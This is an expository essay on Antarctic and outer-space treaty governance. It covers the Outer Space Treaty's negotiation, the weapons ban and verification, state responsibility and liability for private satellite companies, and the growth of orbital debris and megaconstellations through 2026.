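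The Consultative Parties have had similar trouble on land. Their 2025 meeting in Milan left the Canadian and Belarusian applications undecided, and both failed at Hiroshima in 2026. ASOC, a coalition of conservation groups, reports in *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026) that a small minority at Hiroshima also stopped the others from declaring the emperor penguin a specially protected species, though the International Union for Conservation of Nature had classed it as endangered earlier that year. The members made progress towards a framework on tourism but adopted no binding rules. They did publish their minutes within a month, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pushed for it. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, describes this as a break with a habit of secrecy.

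### A regime that tightens, or one that is stuck

There is a good case that the Antarctic regime can tighten its own rules. Between 1977 and 1991 its members moved from a voluntary moratorium on mining to a licensing system and then to a ban, before anyone had opened a mine. They agreed on the Ross Sea reserve two years after Russia annexed Crimea, so hostility between members does not rule out new protection. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reports that routine work also continued at the 2025 meeting of CCAMLR, the fisheries commission, which renewed dozens of measures and adopted a new control on transfers of catch between ships. Australia cited that meeting as evidence that CCAMLR works, because the members had refused to raise the krill trigger.

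For the past decade, though, the gloomier view fits better. At one meeting, CCAMLR could not agree to a review of its own performance because one member objected, although the European Union had offered to pay for it. Ukraine told the same meeting that Russia had imprisoned a long-serving scientist from the Ukrainian delegation on charges related to his work at CCAMLR. In practice, consensus gives each member a veto, although Australia insisted that it "is about moving together, not a right of veto".

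Because any member can veto a decision, a deadlock leaves existing rules in force unless they have an end date. The mining ban has no end date, so a deadlock keeps it in place, and the krill trigger survived the 2025 meeting for much the same reason. The rule that spread the krill catch had an end date and lapsed when members failed to reach a consensus to renew it. If marine reserves had end dates, as China demands, each would eventually need every member's consent to continue. The interests involved have also changed. In 1991 there was no Antarctic mining industry to resist a ban, whereas about eleven krill vessels were working in the Atlantic sector in 2026.

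## The Outer Space Treaty: no national claims and no nuclear weapons in orbit

The Antarctic negotiators had to work around territorial claims that seven countries had already made. Nobody had claimed any part of outer space when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, but it was unclear what law applied there, including whether a satellite needed permission to pass over a foreign country.

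Lawyers could reason about outer space from air law or from the law of the sea. Each state controls the airspace above its territory, so a foreign aircraft needs its consent to enter. On the high seas no state is sovereign, and ships of every country may pass. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about ninety minutes, passes over dozens of countries and cannot steer around them. Under air law, a single unfriendly government could have made almost any satellite illegal by refusing consent. M. J. Peterson's *The Use of Analogies in Developing Outer Space Law* (1997) examines how negotiators used such comparisons.

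Practice soon favoured treating space like the high seas rather than like national airspace. According to Buono's *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), a history of American space diplomacy, the State Department's legal counsel pointed out that no government had objected when Sputnik passed overhead. That precedent suited the United States, which was developing spy satellites. The Soviet Union, which had more to hide, argued from air law that spying from a balloon, an aircraft or a satellite violated the sovereignty of the country below, even though its own Sputnik had been the first satellite to cross other countries' territory. It dropped the objection in 1963, by which time it had useful spy satellites of its own. Buono adds that Soviet leaders had also begun to see that secrecy led the Americans to overestimate Soviet strength.

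Antarctica was a closer match for the Moon than the sea was. A lunar base, unlike a passing ship, would occupy ground, and its owner might claim the land around it. Like the Moon, Antarctica was solid ground with no inhabitants, and only a few countries could reach it. The negotiators could also take language on peaceful use, military bases and inspection from the Antarctic Treaty. Since nobody had a claim on the Moon to protect, they could forbid claims outright rather than just freeze them as the Antarctic Treaty had.

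### Whether to write the law first

Many government lawyers thought it was too early to make laws for space. Chester Ward, the US Navy's chief lawyer, wrote seven months before Sputnik that making such laws before people understood spacecraft and the conditions they would fly in would be "just as futile" as drawing up a highway code without knowing how cars and drivers perform. The State Department's counsel feared that hasty rules would cause conflict.

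The other side pointed to the atomic bomb. Governments had failed to put it under international control in the 1940s, and by the time they tried again they were in an arms race. They argued that if lawyers waited for the facts before making rules, a rival might already have weapons by then.

The governments moved in stages. On 20 December 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1721, which declared that international law applied in space, that all states were free to explore it and that none could appropriate it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so governments could try out the principles for a few years before ratifying a treaty.

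### Kennedy gives up inspection

Agreement on weapons took longer. President Eisenhower had proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space in 1960, on condition that the UN could verify it. In the spring of 1962, Canada surprised the US government by suggesting a ban separate from any wider disarmament deal. A committee of senior American officials advised President Kennedy to oppose it.

Defence officials disliked a ban without inspection, but *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) shows that they did not want inspection either. Foreign inspectors near American spacecraft might have learned about the spy satellites, and even the existence of the office that ran them was secret. The United States also had no means of detecting a warhead in orbit. Kennedy asked whether the insistence on inspection "must be maintained on all subjects" and told the officials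 to study a ban that each side would police with its own intelligence.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected. They feared that a ban would hamper American military programmes, set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and let the Soviets develop an orbital weapon in secret while the United States held back. Kennedy overruled them in October 1962, but the Soviet government replied that it would accept a ban only if the United States also removed its bases from Europe and Asia.

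The Cuban missile crisis, later that month, made both governments keener on arms control. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat told the State Department's Raymond Garthoff privately that Moscow had been "very wary" of demands for inspection. Garthoff replied that there would be none. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly offered a ban without mentioning bases.

The Pentagon preferred the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons", and the Joint Chiefs hoped it would leave room for small nuclear weapons in orbit, such as ones for attacking satellites. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told a meeting on 8 October 1963 that everyone would take the phrase to include all nuclear weapons. If the United States could not say so when asked, he said, "we had better not go into the arrangement at all", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October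 8, among Committee of Principals*. The Chiefs' representative gave way.

According to the U.S. Department of State, Kennedy wanted a General Assembly resolution because it "would avoid Congressional problems". On 17 October the Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation, calling on states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. In December it adopted a longer declaration of principles, which repeated the rule against national claims and made states liable for damage caused by their spacecraft.

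### What an orbital bomb was worth

American intelligence agencies had assessed orbital bombs that July. Their *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963), which the State Department later published, concluded that the Soviet Union could orbit one or a few nuclear weapons at any time for about $50 million each. They would have been poor weapons. Unlike a missile in a silo, which can be launched at its target at any time, a weapon in orbit has to wait until its path brings it close. A satellite in a low orbit would need replacing after a week to several months. Existing Soviet technology would put the warhead within five to ten nautical miles of its target at best.

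A country could make up for the waiting by keeping many weapons in orbit, but this would be very expensive. The analysts considered a force of 80 to 200, enough to attack 10 to 25 American targets within an hour or two. It would cost $4–12 billion to set up and the same again every year. The Soviet Union was then spending about $6–6.5 billion a year on all its long-range bombers, missiles and missile submarines. Over five years, even 10 to 25 orbital weapons would cost more than five times as much as the same number of large missiles in protected silos.

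The agencies worried more that the Soviet leadership might put a single bomb in orbit as a stunt, to recover the prestige it had lost over Cuba. The bomb would hang over everyone like a "sword of Damocles". The agencies put the chance of such a launch in the near term at less than even.

These figures largely explain why the ban was possible. Kennedy gave up inspection, which his spy-satellite officials did not want, and a weapon that his deputy secretary of defence had publicly called "not a rational military strategy". The Soviets gave up their demand about American bases and tacitly dropped their objection to spy satellites, which Buono considers Washington's biggest gain. Both sides kept the missiles that made orbital bombs redundant.

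Some people at the time thought the two governments were giving up something of military value. The Joint Chiefs expected technical progress to make orbital weapons competitive with missiles. Thomas Schelling, the leading theorist of nuclear deterrence, argued that bombs in orbit might make war less likely, since an attacker could not be sure of destroying them along with everything else. The intelligence agencies called it "extremely hazardous" to predict Soviet decisions many years ahead. So the two governments gave up an option that looked bad in 1963 but might have looked better in 1975. The historian Walter McDougall later dismissed the 1967 treaty as "all show and no substance" on demilitarisation. That seems too harsh, since the Soviets could have put a cheap bomb in orbit for show, and it could have started the arms race that both sides wanted to avoid.

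### The drafts of 1966

In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, warned that states would need a treaty governing the Moon within a few years. Within six weeks a Soviet probe made a soft landing there. American officials began to fear that astronauts would land before a treaty was in place, and in May 1966 President Johnson proposed one that drew on the Antarctic Treaty and the earlier resolutions.

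Goldberg later estimated that the American and Soviet drafts were in 80 percent agreement. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope easily because it did not interfere with any American plans.

Two disputes nearly stopped the talks. The Americans wanted access to lunar bases "at all times", while the Soviets wanted visits only on a reciprocal basis. The Soviets also demanded that any country hosting a satellite-tracking station for one party offer the same to every other party. Rusk warned that on those terms the two superpowers might be the only signatories, and Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all had tracking agreements with the United States, objected too. The Soviets dropped the demand about tracking stations, and in return the Americans accepted reciprocity and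 advance notice for visits.

Poorer countries had their own complaints. India considered it "disastrous" that the ban left out conventional weapons. Egypt wanted the treaty to require space powers to provide facilities for other countries, but did not get this. President Tubman of Liberia called for a halt to space exploration for up to ten years, arguing that human knowledge so often outran human understanding. Brazil succeeded in getting a promise that space activities would benefit all countries moved from the preamble, which sets out aims, into Article I.

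The General Assembly approved the treaty unanimously on 19 December 1966. The US Senate followed in April by 88 votes to 0.

### Articles I, II and IV

Article I contains the promise of benefit that Brazil wanted and the phrase "the province of all mankind". It also gives every state the freedom to explore and use space without discrimination, and free access to all areas of celestial bodies. These freedoms are fairly definite, but the promise is vague because the article does not oblige anyone to share money, data or technology.

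Article II bars national appropriation of space or any celestial body by claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other ...". On Earth, states have often gained title to land by occupying it for a long time, but under Article II a state could run a base on the Moon for fifty years and own none of the ground beneath it. The article does not mention extracted minerals, and both superpowers later maintained that they had a right to exploit them. A separate article makes governments responsible for what their private companies do in space.

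In the first paragraph of Article IV, states promise not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, but allows military personnel for research and other peaceful work, as in Antarctica. The peaceful-purposes requirement does not apply to the space between celestial bodies, including all orbits around the Earth.

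| Activity | In orbit around the Earth | On the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Stationing a nuclear weapon | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Testing a conventional weapon | Not forbidden by Article IV | Forbidden |
| Running a military base | Not forbidden by Article IV | Forbidden |
| Spying or guiding troops by satellite | Allowed | Not applicable |
| Sending a nuclear missile through space to a target on Earth | Allowed, if it does not enter orbit | Not applicable |

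General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, could therefore assure the Senate that the treaty would not hold back American military work in space. He expected that work to double, since the United States would need more satellites to watch for Soviet cheating.

### Inspection where there was nothing to inspect

Article XII opens all stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. This is weaker than the Antarctic rule, under which observers may enter any station at any time. Some American lawyers feared that the Soviet government could refuse visits to its bases if it never asked to visit American ones.

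The treaty provides no inspection in orbit, where states were far more likely to put a nuclear weapon. The American military had been planning a satellite interceptor, Program 922, that could have approached other satellites with a detector for nuclear material. Porteous reports that the program lost its funding during the Vietnam War and never flew a test. Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance admitted to sceptics that the Soviets could orbit a few nuclear weapons without being caught, but argued that a few would not matter.

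That reasoning depended on space staying fairly empty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said in 1963 that 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be "a reason to worry". By 2025, according to Porteous, more than 48,600 objects were being tracked. The Americans had at least foreseen that they might change their minds. The State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8* shows that they planned a public statement giving them grounds to raise verification again.

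States have not yet added inspection to the treaty. In 2024 the American government announced that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which President Putin denied, and other countries had no neutral inspector to check the claim. Porteous argues that modern sensors and the practice of flying one satellite close to another have removed the old technical obstacles to inspection. The inspecting satellite would still have to get very near, because radiation from a warhead weakens with the square of the distance, and the owner of the inspected satellite would have to tolerate the approach.

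### The Soviet fractional orbital bomb

The first test of Article IV was a Soviet weapon, the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). The Soviet Union carried out the system's first fully successful launch on 25 January 1967, two days before the treaty's signing ceremony. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara revealed the programme on 3 November, less than a month after the treaty took effect.

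In the Pentagon's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), he explained how it worked. An ordinary intercontinental missile follows an arc that peaks at about 800 miles. A FOBS missile enters a very low orbit, about 100 miles up, and fires a braking rocket to bring the warhead down before completing one orbit. It could fly under the beams of the American early-warning radars or approach from the south, where there were none. Defenders could not tell where it would land until about three minutes before impact.

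In exchange, the missile carried a smaller warhead and was much less accurate. McNamara, who was unworried or wanted to seem so, thought it was probably meant to catch American bombers on the ground, and said that new radars would restore about fifteen minutes of warning.

American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet weapon broke the treaty. Some at the State Department and NASA thought it plainly did, since it entered orbit. McNamara thought a weapon that came down before completing a full orbit was not in breach, though he told reporters that sending it round several times would be "a violation of an agreement". The White House also argued that the tests carried no nuclear warheads, and that the Soviets would presumably fit them only in wartime, as with any other missile. Article IV forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but not building a rocket that could do it. A document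 released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) shows that American officials had expected the Soviets to defend orbital rockets with this same argument.

American officials had known for years that such a weapon was possible. The July 1963 intelligence estimate judged the Soviet Union capable of developing one between 1965 and 1970 but did not predict that it would. Neither the 1963 resolution nor the treaty mentions fractional orbits. A stricter text would have had to distinguish missiles that briefly enter orbit from those that almost do, and it might have raised awkward questions about ordinary missiles, which neither side would give up.

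The Soviet Union stopped testing the system in 1971 and never put a warhead in orbit. Buono cites a Russian military report that attributes the slowdown to the weakness of American missile defences, which left the Soviets with little need to evade them. The treaty may have had some influence, but there is little evidence that it did. In 1979 the American and Soviet governments agreed to ban fractional orbital missiles by name in the SALT II arms treaty, which never entered into force. China has since invested in an orbital bombardment system to get past future American missile defences, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025).

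### The same ban on the ocean floor

The superpowers soon applied the same formula to the seabed. In 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military installations on the seabed more than 12 miles from shore. The United States wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction, partly because its navy relied on listening devices on the seabed to track Soviet submarines. The Seabed Arms Control Treaty, which opened for signature in February 1971 and took effect in May 1972, bans only weapons of mass destruction, as the United States wanted, and applies beyond the 12-mile limit that the Soviet Union proposed.

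Article I of that treaty forbids states to fix nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction to the seabed, or to build launchers and stores for them there. The ban is narrower than the one in space, because a state may still place such weapons within 12 miles of its own coast. The treaty also doesn't prohibit conventional military bases on the ocean floor, which are illegal on the Moon. It leaves the question of who owns the seabed to other negotiations.

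Verification is limited too. A party may watch what others do on the seabed as long as it does not interfere. If it remains suspicious, it can ask for consultations, propose a joint inspection or go to the UN Security Council, but it has no right to enter an installation.

The treaty also did not restrict missile submarines, which could carry nuclear weapons through the same waters and were much harder to find than a launcher fixed to the seabed. American officials explained that a submarine resting on the seabed would count as a ship and so would not violate the treaty.

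## Governments' responsibility for private space companies

The Outer Space Treaty binds states, and companies cannot sign it. Its negotiators therefore had to decide whether companies could operate in space and, if so, who would be responsible when one broke the rules.

The Soviet Union wanted to keep companies out of space, and its 1962 draft declaration reserved space activity "solely and exclusively" to states. Von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, attributes this position to communist ideology. The United States could hardly agree, because in July 1962 NASA launched Telstar, a communications satellite owned by the telephone company AT&T, and in August Congress passed a law to set up Comsat, a private company that would run more such satellites.

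The compromise allowed companies to operate in space on condition that governments took responsibility for them. It first appeared in the UN General Assembly's declaration of December 1963, and the Soviet government had adopted it by 1966. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* recounts that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty comes almost word for word from the Soviet draft, and that the American draft had no such clause. The article allowed American companies to operate in space while letting the Soviets hold the US government responsible for anything those companies did.

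Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. The activities of non-governmental entities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The term "non-governmental entities" plainly covers private actors, although Sandler (2025) writes in *Governing Outer Space* that the treaty does not mention them.

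Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, as lawyers usually read it, is stricter than the general law of state responsibility. Normally a state is responsible for its officials and for people acting on its instructions or under its control, but not for other private conduct. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and for endorsing the occupation afterwards, but not for the initial attack itself. Under the usual reading of Article VI, a government is responsible for what its companies do in space as if it had done it itself. If an American company put a nuclear weapon in orbit, the United States would be in breach of the treaty even if no official had known. On a narrower reading, the government would be responsible only for its own poor supervision.

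### Responsibility and liability

A separate article, Article VII, covers payment for damage, and the Liability Convention of 1972 adds the details. The Convention makes every "launching state" liable, a term that covers any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A launch can have several launching states, and the victim's government may claim the full sum from any of them.

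| | Responsibility | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Article VI | Article VII and the Liability Convention |
| Which state answers | The state whose "national activity" it is | Every launching state |
| What triggers it | A breach of the treaty | Damage, even without a breach |
| What the state owes | An end to the breach, and reparation | Compensation |

Responsibility for a satellite and liability for the damage it causes can fall on different governments. In 1998 the Dutch company New Skies took over several satellites that were already in orbit. The Dutch government later told the UN that it was responsible for their operation under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but that it was not a launching state. On that view, the launching states would have to pay for any damage, although they no longer had any say over the satellites.

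### One satellite, from licence to claim

If a Californian company wanted to photograph crops from orbit and booked a rocket from Florida, the mission would need three American licences, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launch and has other agencies review the payload. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio link and applies its rules on debris. The Office of Space Commerce, part of the Commerce Department, licenses the photography.

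After the launch, the US government enters the satellite in its national register and sends the UN basic facts such as its orbit and general function. The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires this. The state of registry keeps legal jurisdiction over the satellite, and The Space Review's *Galactic governance* says the data help to identify whose object it is if something goes wrong. Regulators continue their supervision through licence conditions, which they can enforce with penalties.

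Suppose that years later a fuel tank from the satellite falls through the roof of a Spanish farmhouse. The United States is liable even if nobody was careless. Spain has a year to present a claim through diplomatic channels, and the farmer does not have to sue in an American court first. If the two governments cannot settle within another year, either can request a claims commission, whose decision is binding only if both have agreed that it will be. American law determines whether the company must repay the US government. An American farmer in Kansas could not use the Convention, because it does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals.

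If the satellite hits a Japanese satellite instead, Japan has to prove fault. The usual reason given for the difference is that satellite operators have accepted the risks of space, whereas people on the ground have not. States have never agreed on what a careful operator must do. As a result, Sandler argues, fault is "essentially impossible" to prove and the rule does little to discourage debris. When an American company's working satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009, neither government brought a claim under the Convention.

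### Cosmos 954 and Swarm

Canada is the only state to have made a claim under the Liability Convention. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge, thinly populated area. Canadian and American teams spent months looking for the pieces. Canada asked for about C$6 million, less than half the cost of the operation.

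Radioactive debris from the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell on Canada but hurt nobody. The Liability Convention defines damage as harm to people or property, so Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability, which left open whether the Convention covers that kind of harm. Cosmos 954 belonged to a government, but a launching state would owe the same compensation for damage caused by a private satellite.

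In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to license four satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up. They were about 10 centimetres across and less than 3 centimetres thick, and the FCC doubted that American radars could reliably track objects that small. Swarm launched them anyway the following month, on an Indian rocket. In December 2018 it agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer oversight, and in 2019 the FCC licensed it to operate 150 satellites.

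The FCC could punish Swarm only because American communications law allowed it to. Article VI gave the US government a duty to control the company, but no power to fine it. India, as a launching state, could also have been liable for damage caused by satellites that an American regulator had turned down.

### Where the chain breaks

The treaty does not define "national activities" or "the appropriate State Party". According to Völkerrechtsblog, the traditional interpretation is that national activities are those of a state's nationals. That does not settle the case of a company that has its registered office in Luxembourg, employs engineers in California and launches its satellite from New Zealand. Article VI also uses the word "national" inconsistently, including it in the sentence on responsibility but not in the one on authorisation. Völkerrechtsblog considers whether this was careless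 drafting or a deliberate ambiguity that let the superpowers sign the same text and read it differently.

Sandler proposes that the treaty's parties meet regularly to agree on what its terms mean, which would not require new ratification. The idea is sensible, though the Antarctic parties meet every year and still deadlock.

National laws fill the gap in different ways. *Authorization of Space Activities*, by Aoki, Jah and Hobe, explains that most states with space laws cover activities on their territory and those of their citizens and companies abroad, but some cover only one or the other. A company can therefore look for a government with few requirements, as shipowners can when choosing where to register their ships. In 2021 Rwanda applied to the UN's telecommunications agency for radio frequencies for more than 300,000 satellites, a project of E-Space, the company of the American entrepreneur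 Greg Wyler. The application shows how freely a company can choose its government, though it is not evidence that Rwanda's rules are lax.

Even in the United States, which has the most space companies, some activities have no clear regulator. The Office of Space Commerce concedes that making products in orbit, servicing satellites, orbital computing, commercial space stations and work on the Moon fall outside existing legislative authority. The FAA can review a satellite-repair robot before launch, and the FCC can license its radio, but neither has a clear mandate to supervise the robot as it approaches another country's satellite.

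The growing number of launches and satellites also makes supervision harder. The United States went from 54 launches in 2021 to 199 in 2025, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Mike Haridopolos*, and one rocket can carry dozens of satellites. Regulators license large constellations as a block because they could not examine thousands of nearly identical satellites one by one. This is a reasonable way to grant permission, but a single satellite can still fail or drift, and continuing supervision then depends largely on what the operator reports.

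### American and European rules in 2026

American politicians have tried for over a decade to close the gap in their own law. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) recounts that Congress asked the Obama administration for a plan in 2015. The administration chose the Department of Transportation as the regulator, but Republicans in Congress preferred Commerce, and a bill to give Commerce the job narrowly failed in 2018. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Congress a proposal as a House committee was about to take up a different bill, and the effort stalled again.

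In March 2026 the Trump administration's Office of Space Commerce, acting without Congress, proposed a voluntary "Space Commerce Certification" for novel activities. One application could cover many spacecraft, and the office would decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed, with a presumption of approval. An agency that objected would have to show that the risk was "specific and compelling" and that no less restrictive measure would deal with it. Applicants would attest that their spacecraft was not a weapon and carried no weapons of mass destruction, and this signed statement would be the means of applying the treaty's weapons ban to the company. Supervision after approval could consist of periodic attestations and limited reporting, with closer attention if something went wrong.

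Haridopolos, who chairs the House space subcommittee, told a hearing in July that the plan would help the United States meet its duties under Article VI. It would help only in part, because the treaty makes authorisation compulsory, whereas a company could decline the certificate and rely on its launch and radio licences, which leave the gap open. The pilot phase, for which companies had until 5 October to express interest, is weaker still. The Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (2026) states that a certificate will by itself have "no direct legal effect", and the FCC and FAA can decide whether to consider it. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that it may add to companies' uncertainty.

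At the July hearing the full committee's chairman, Brian Babin, would not say whether the plan was enough or whether Congress needed to legislate. In November the FAA proposed new rules on aborting rocket flights and on the risks of reentry, ahead of a wider licensing overhaul in 2027 (Ryan 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*). These proposals cover launch and reentry, which already have a regulator, but do not address the activities in between.

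The European Commission proposed a binding law, the EU Space Act, in June 2025, covering safety, security and environmental effects. In May 2026 member states thought the text was improving but still disagreed about its scope, the treatment of satellites with both civil and military uses, and how to organise oversight, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)*. The EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, argued that satellites with military uses should meet the same technical requirements as other satellites because they pose the same risk of collision and debris. He hoped for a deal in the second half of 2026, as Agence Europe reports in *Member states note progress on Space Act*.

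That now looks unlikely. The European Parliament's industry committee adopted its position only in November, by 72 votes to one, and backed opening negotiations with the member states. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026) reports that the committee also wants tighter conditions for foreign operators. They could enter the EU market if the EU recognised their home country's rules as comparable. Recognition would last four years, with a possible one-year renewal, and would depend on equal access for European companies. Companies would then have less reason to choose a lenient government, since those with European customers would have to meet comparable standards anyway. The EU is not a party to the Outer Space Treaty, so each member state would still be responsible for its own companies.

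### Why the clause has lasted

Article VI has survived the growth of a private industry largely because it contains so little detail. It specifies which government is responsible for a company and leaves the rest to national law, including what a company must prove to get a licence, how much insurance it needs and what the penalties are for breaking the rules. Governments could write rules for private rockets or satellite repairs without renegotiating the treaty. The seabed rules similarly rely on a sponsoring state, and some proposals for AI copy Article VI.

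It also helped that the few American firms with plans for space in 1963 depended on NASA to launch their satellites, so they had little power to resist government control. A mature industry with its own rockets might have fought harder against a duty of continuing supervision.

Liability gave governments a financial reason to write the national laws, because a state that lets a company launch without checks risks paying for any damage. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 therefore made operators reimburse the government for claims against it, and the United States requires launch companies to insure against damage to others. This incentive is strongest for objects that fall to Earth. It is much weaker in orbit, where companies now do most of their business, because a claimant has to prove fault for damage there.

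## How the Outer Space Treaty has aged: debris, large constellations and anti-satellite tests

The Outer Space Treaty has no rule on debris. According to the European Space Agency's latest annual survey of the space environment (ESA 2026), American researchers began to study debris in the early 1960s, but the problem reached international conferences only in the mid-1970s, several years after the treaty was signed. The treaty's drafters also had no fleets of thousands of satellites to consider. They knew about anti-satellite weapons, which both superpowers were developing, but left conventional ones out of the ban in Article IV.

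### Debris by size

Most debris is too small to track, so agencies estimate the amount with statistical models. ESA (2026) updated its figures on 2 November. NASA's public figures, from about 2022, are lower, partly because they are older and partly because NASA's count of large objects includes only known ones.

| Size of object | NASA, about 2022 | ESA, August 2024 | ESA, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
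| Larger than 10 cm | more than 25,000 | 54,000 | 68,450 |
| 1 to 10 cm | about 500,000 | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 mm to 1 cm | about 100 million | 130 million | 230 million |

The top row includes working satellites, about 11,300 of them in ESA's latest estimate. Some of the increase between ESA's two dates may come from changes in the model.

Engineers worry most about the objects in the middle row. An aluminium ball one centimetre across weighs about 1.4 grams. At 10 kilometres a second, a typical closing speed in low orbit, it has about as much energy as a family car at 35 kilometres an hour, concentrated on one spot. Radars cannot reliably track objects that small, so operators cannot steer satellites around them.

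### How collisions lead to more collisions

In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA pointed out that debris could multiply on its own. Engineers usually assume that an impact breaks up a whole satellite if it delivers more than about 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. An average Starlink satellite weighs about 560 kilograms, so a fragment of roughly 450 grams hitting it at 10 kilometres a second would be enough. The break-up would scatter many more fragments, some large enough to destroy another satellite.

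A simple equation shows when this process gets out of hand. If N is the number of objects in a band of altitude, then

dN/dt = L − N/τ + cN²

where L is the number of objects that launches add each year, τ is the average time before air resistance pulls an object down, and c combines the chance that two objects collide with the number of fragments a collision makes. If N doubles, twice as many objects fall out of orbit each year but collisions produce four times as many fragments, because there are about four times as many pairs that could collide. Once N exceeds 1/(cτ), the debris increases even if nobody launches anything.

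Altitude matters so much because τ, the time an object stays in orbit, increases steeply with height. At 500 kilometres, an object typically comes down within several years. At 800 kilometres it can stay up for a century or more, so that band can hold far fewer objects before the amount of debris starts to grow by itself. ESA expects debris in low Earth orbit (below 2,000 kilometres) to keep growing even without further launches.

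A cascade of collisions would be a slow disaster, because ESA's projections of one run over centuries. For now, collisions produce fewer fragments than break-ups with other causes, such as leftover fuel. ESA counts about ten accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades, and propulsion failures produced most of the more than 3,000 catalogued fragments added in 2024. But if current practices continue, ESA expects the long-term risk to reach four times the level it considers sustainable. It bases that level on 2014 launch traffic and good compliance with debris guidelines.

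### Due regard and consultation

Article IX of the treaty comes closest to dealing with these problems. It requires states to carry out their space activities "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties. If a state has reason to believe that its planned activity, or that of its nationals, would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other parties' activities, it must hold consultations before going ahead. A state that expects to suffer such interference may ask for consultations.

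The state planning an activity judges for itself whether it has reason to expect interference. The article does not set a deadline, list the information to be shared or require the parties to agree before the activity begins. It also protects other states' activities rather than the orbits themselves, so slightly raising the risk for everyone may not count as interference. Another clause requires states to avoid "harmful contamination", and some lawyers argue that this covers debris. But the drafters were thinking mostly of microbes, and the clause refers to study and exploration, so it is unclear whether it applies to commercial satellites.

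The law of the sea also uses the phrase "due regard", and there it has had legal effect. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal ruled that Britain had failed to show due regard for Mauritius's rights when it created a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, partly because it had not consulted Mauritius properly. Mauritius could bring the case because the Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for compulsory arbitration. The Outer Space Treaty does not, and no court has decided what due regard requires in orbit.

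Governments have avoided the treaty's consultation procedure even when they had a complaint. In December 2021 China told the UN Secretary-General that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. China relied on Article V, which concerns danger to astronauts, and reminded the United States that governments are responsible for their companies' activities in space. The American government replied that neither approach had met its criteria for an emergency warning. In December 2025 a SpaceX executive complained that a newly launched Chinese satellite had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite and that nobody had shared its planned orbit. The Chinese launch company replied that it had checked its launch against known objects and that the approach came almost two days after the satellites had left its rocket.

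### Seventeen thousand satellites, and a licence for a million

According to Scientific American, only a few hundred satellites were working at any one time until the start of this century. *Satellite statistics* (2026), on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 17,316 active satellites on 26 November 2026. Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, accounts for 11,177 of them, or 65%. ESA gives a lower total of about 15,800 working satellites.

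The same record contains some evidence in Starlink's favour. Starlink, the largest constellation, has crowded the lower part of low Earth orbit but has so far left little debris there. All its active satellites are in that part, where dead objects fall fairly soon, and only 14 dead Starlinks remain in orbit. The lower part holds 32 pieces of catalogued debris, compared with 9,166 in the upper part.

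SpaceX plans to launch many more satellites. In January 2026 the FCC raised its authorisation for second-generation Starlinks to 15,000 and deferred a decision on the rest of the company's request. In October it approved another 15,000 satellites that would connect directly to phones, according to SatNews' *FCC Grants SpaceX Approval* (2026).

On 25 November the FCC approved Starmind, a network of up to a million satellites that would work as data centres in orbit, powered by near-constant sunlight. Its February notice asking for public comments on the application, FCC (2026), quotes SpaceX's description of the plan as a first step towards a civilisation that "can harness the Sun's full power".

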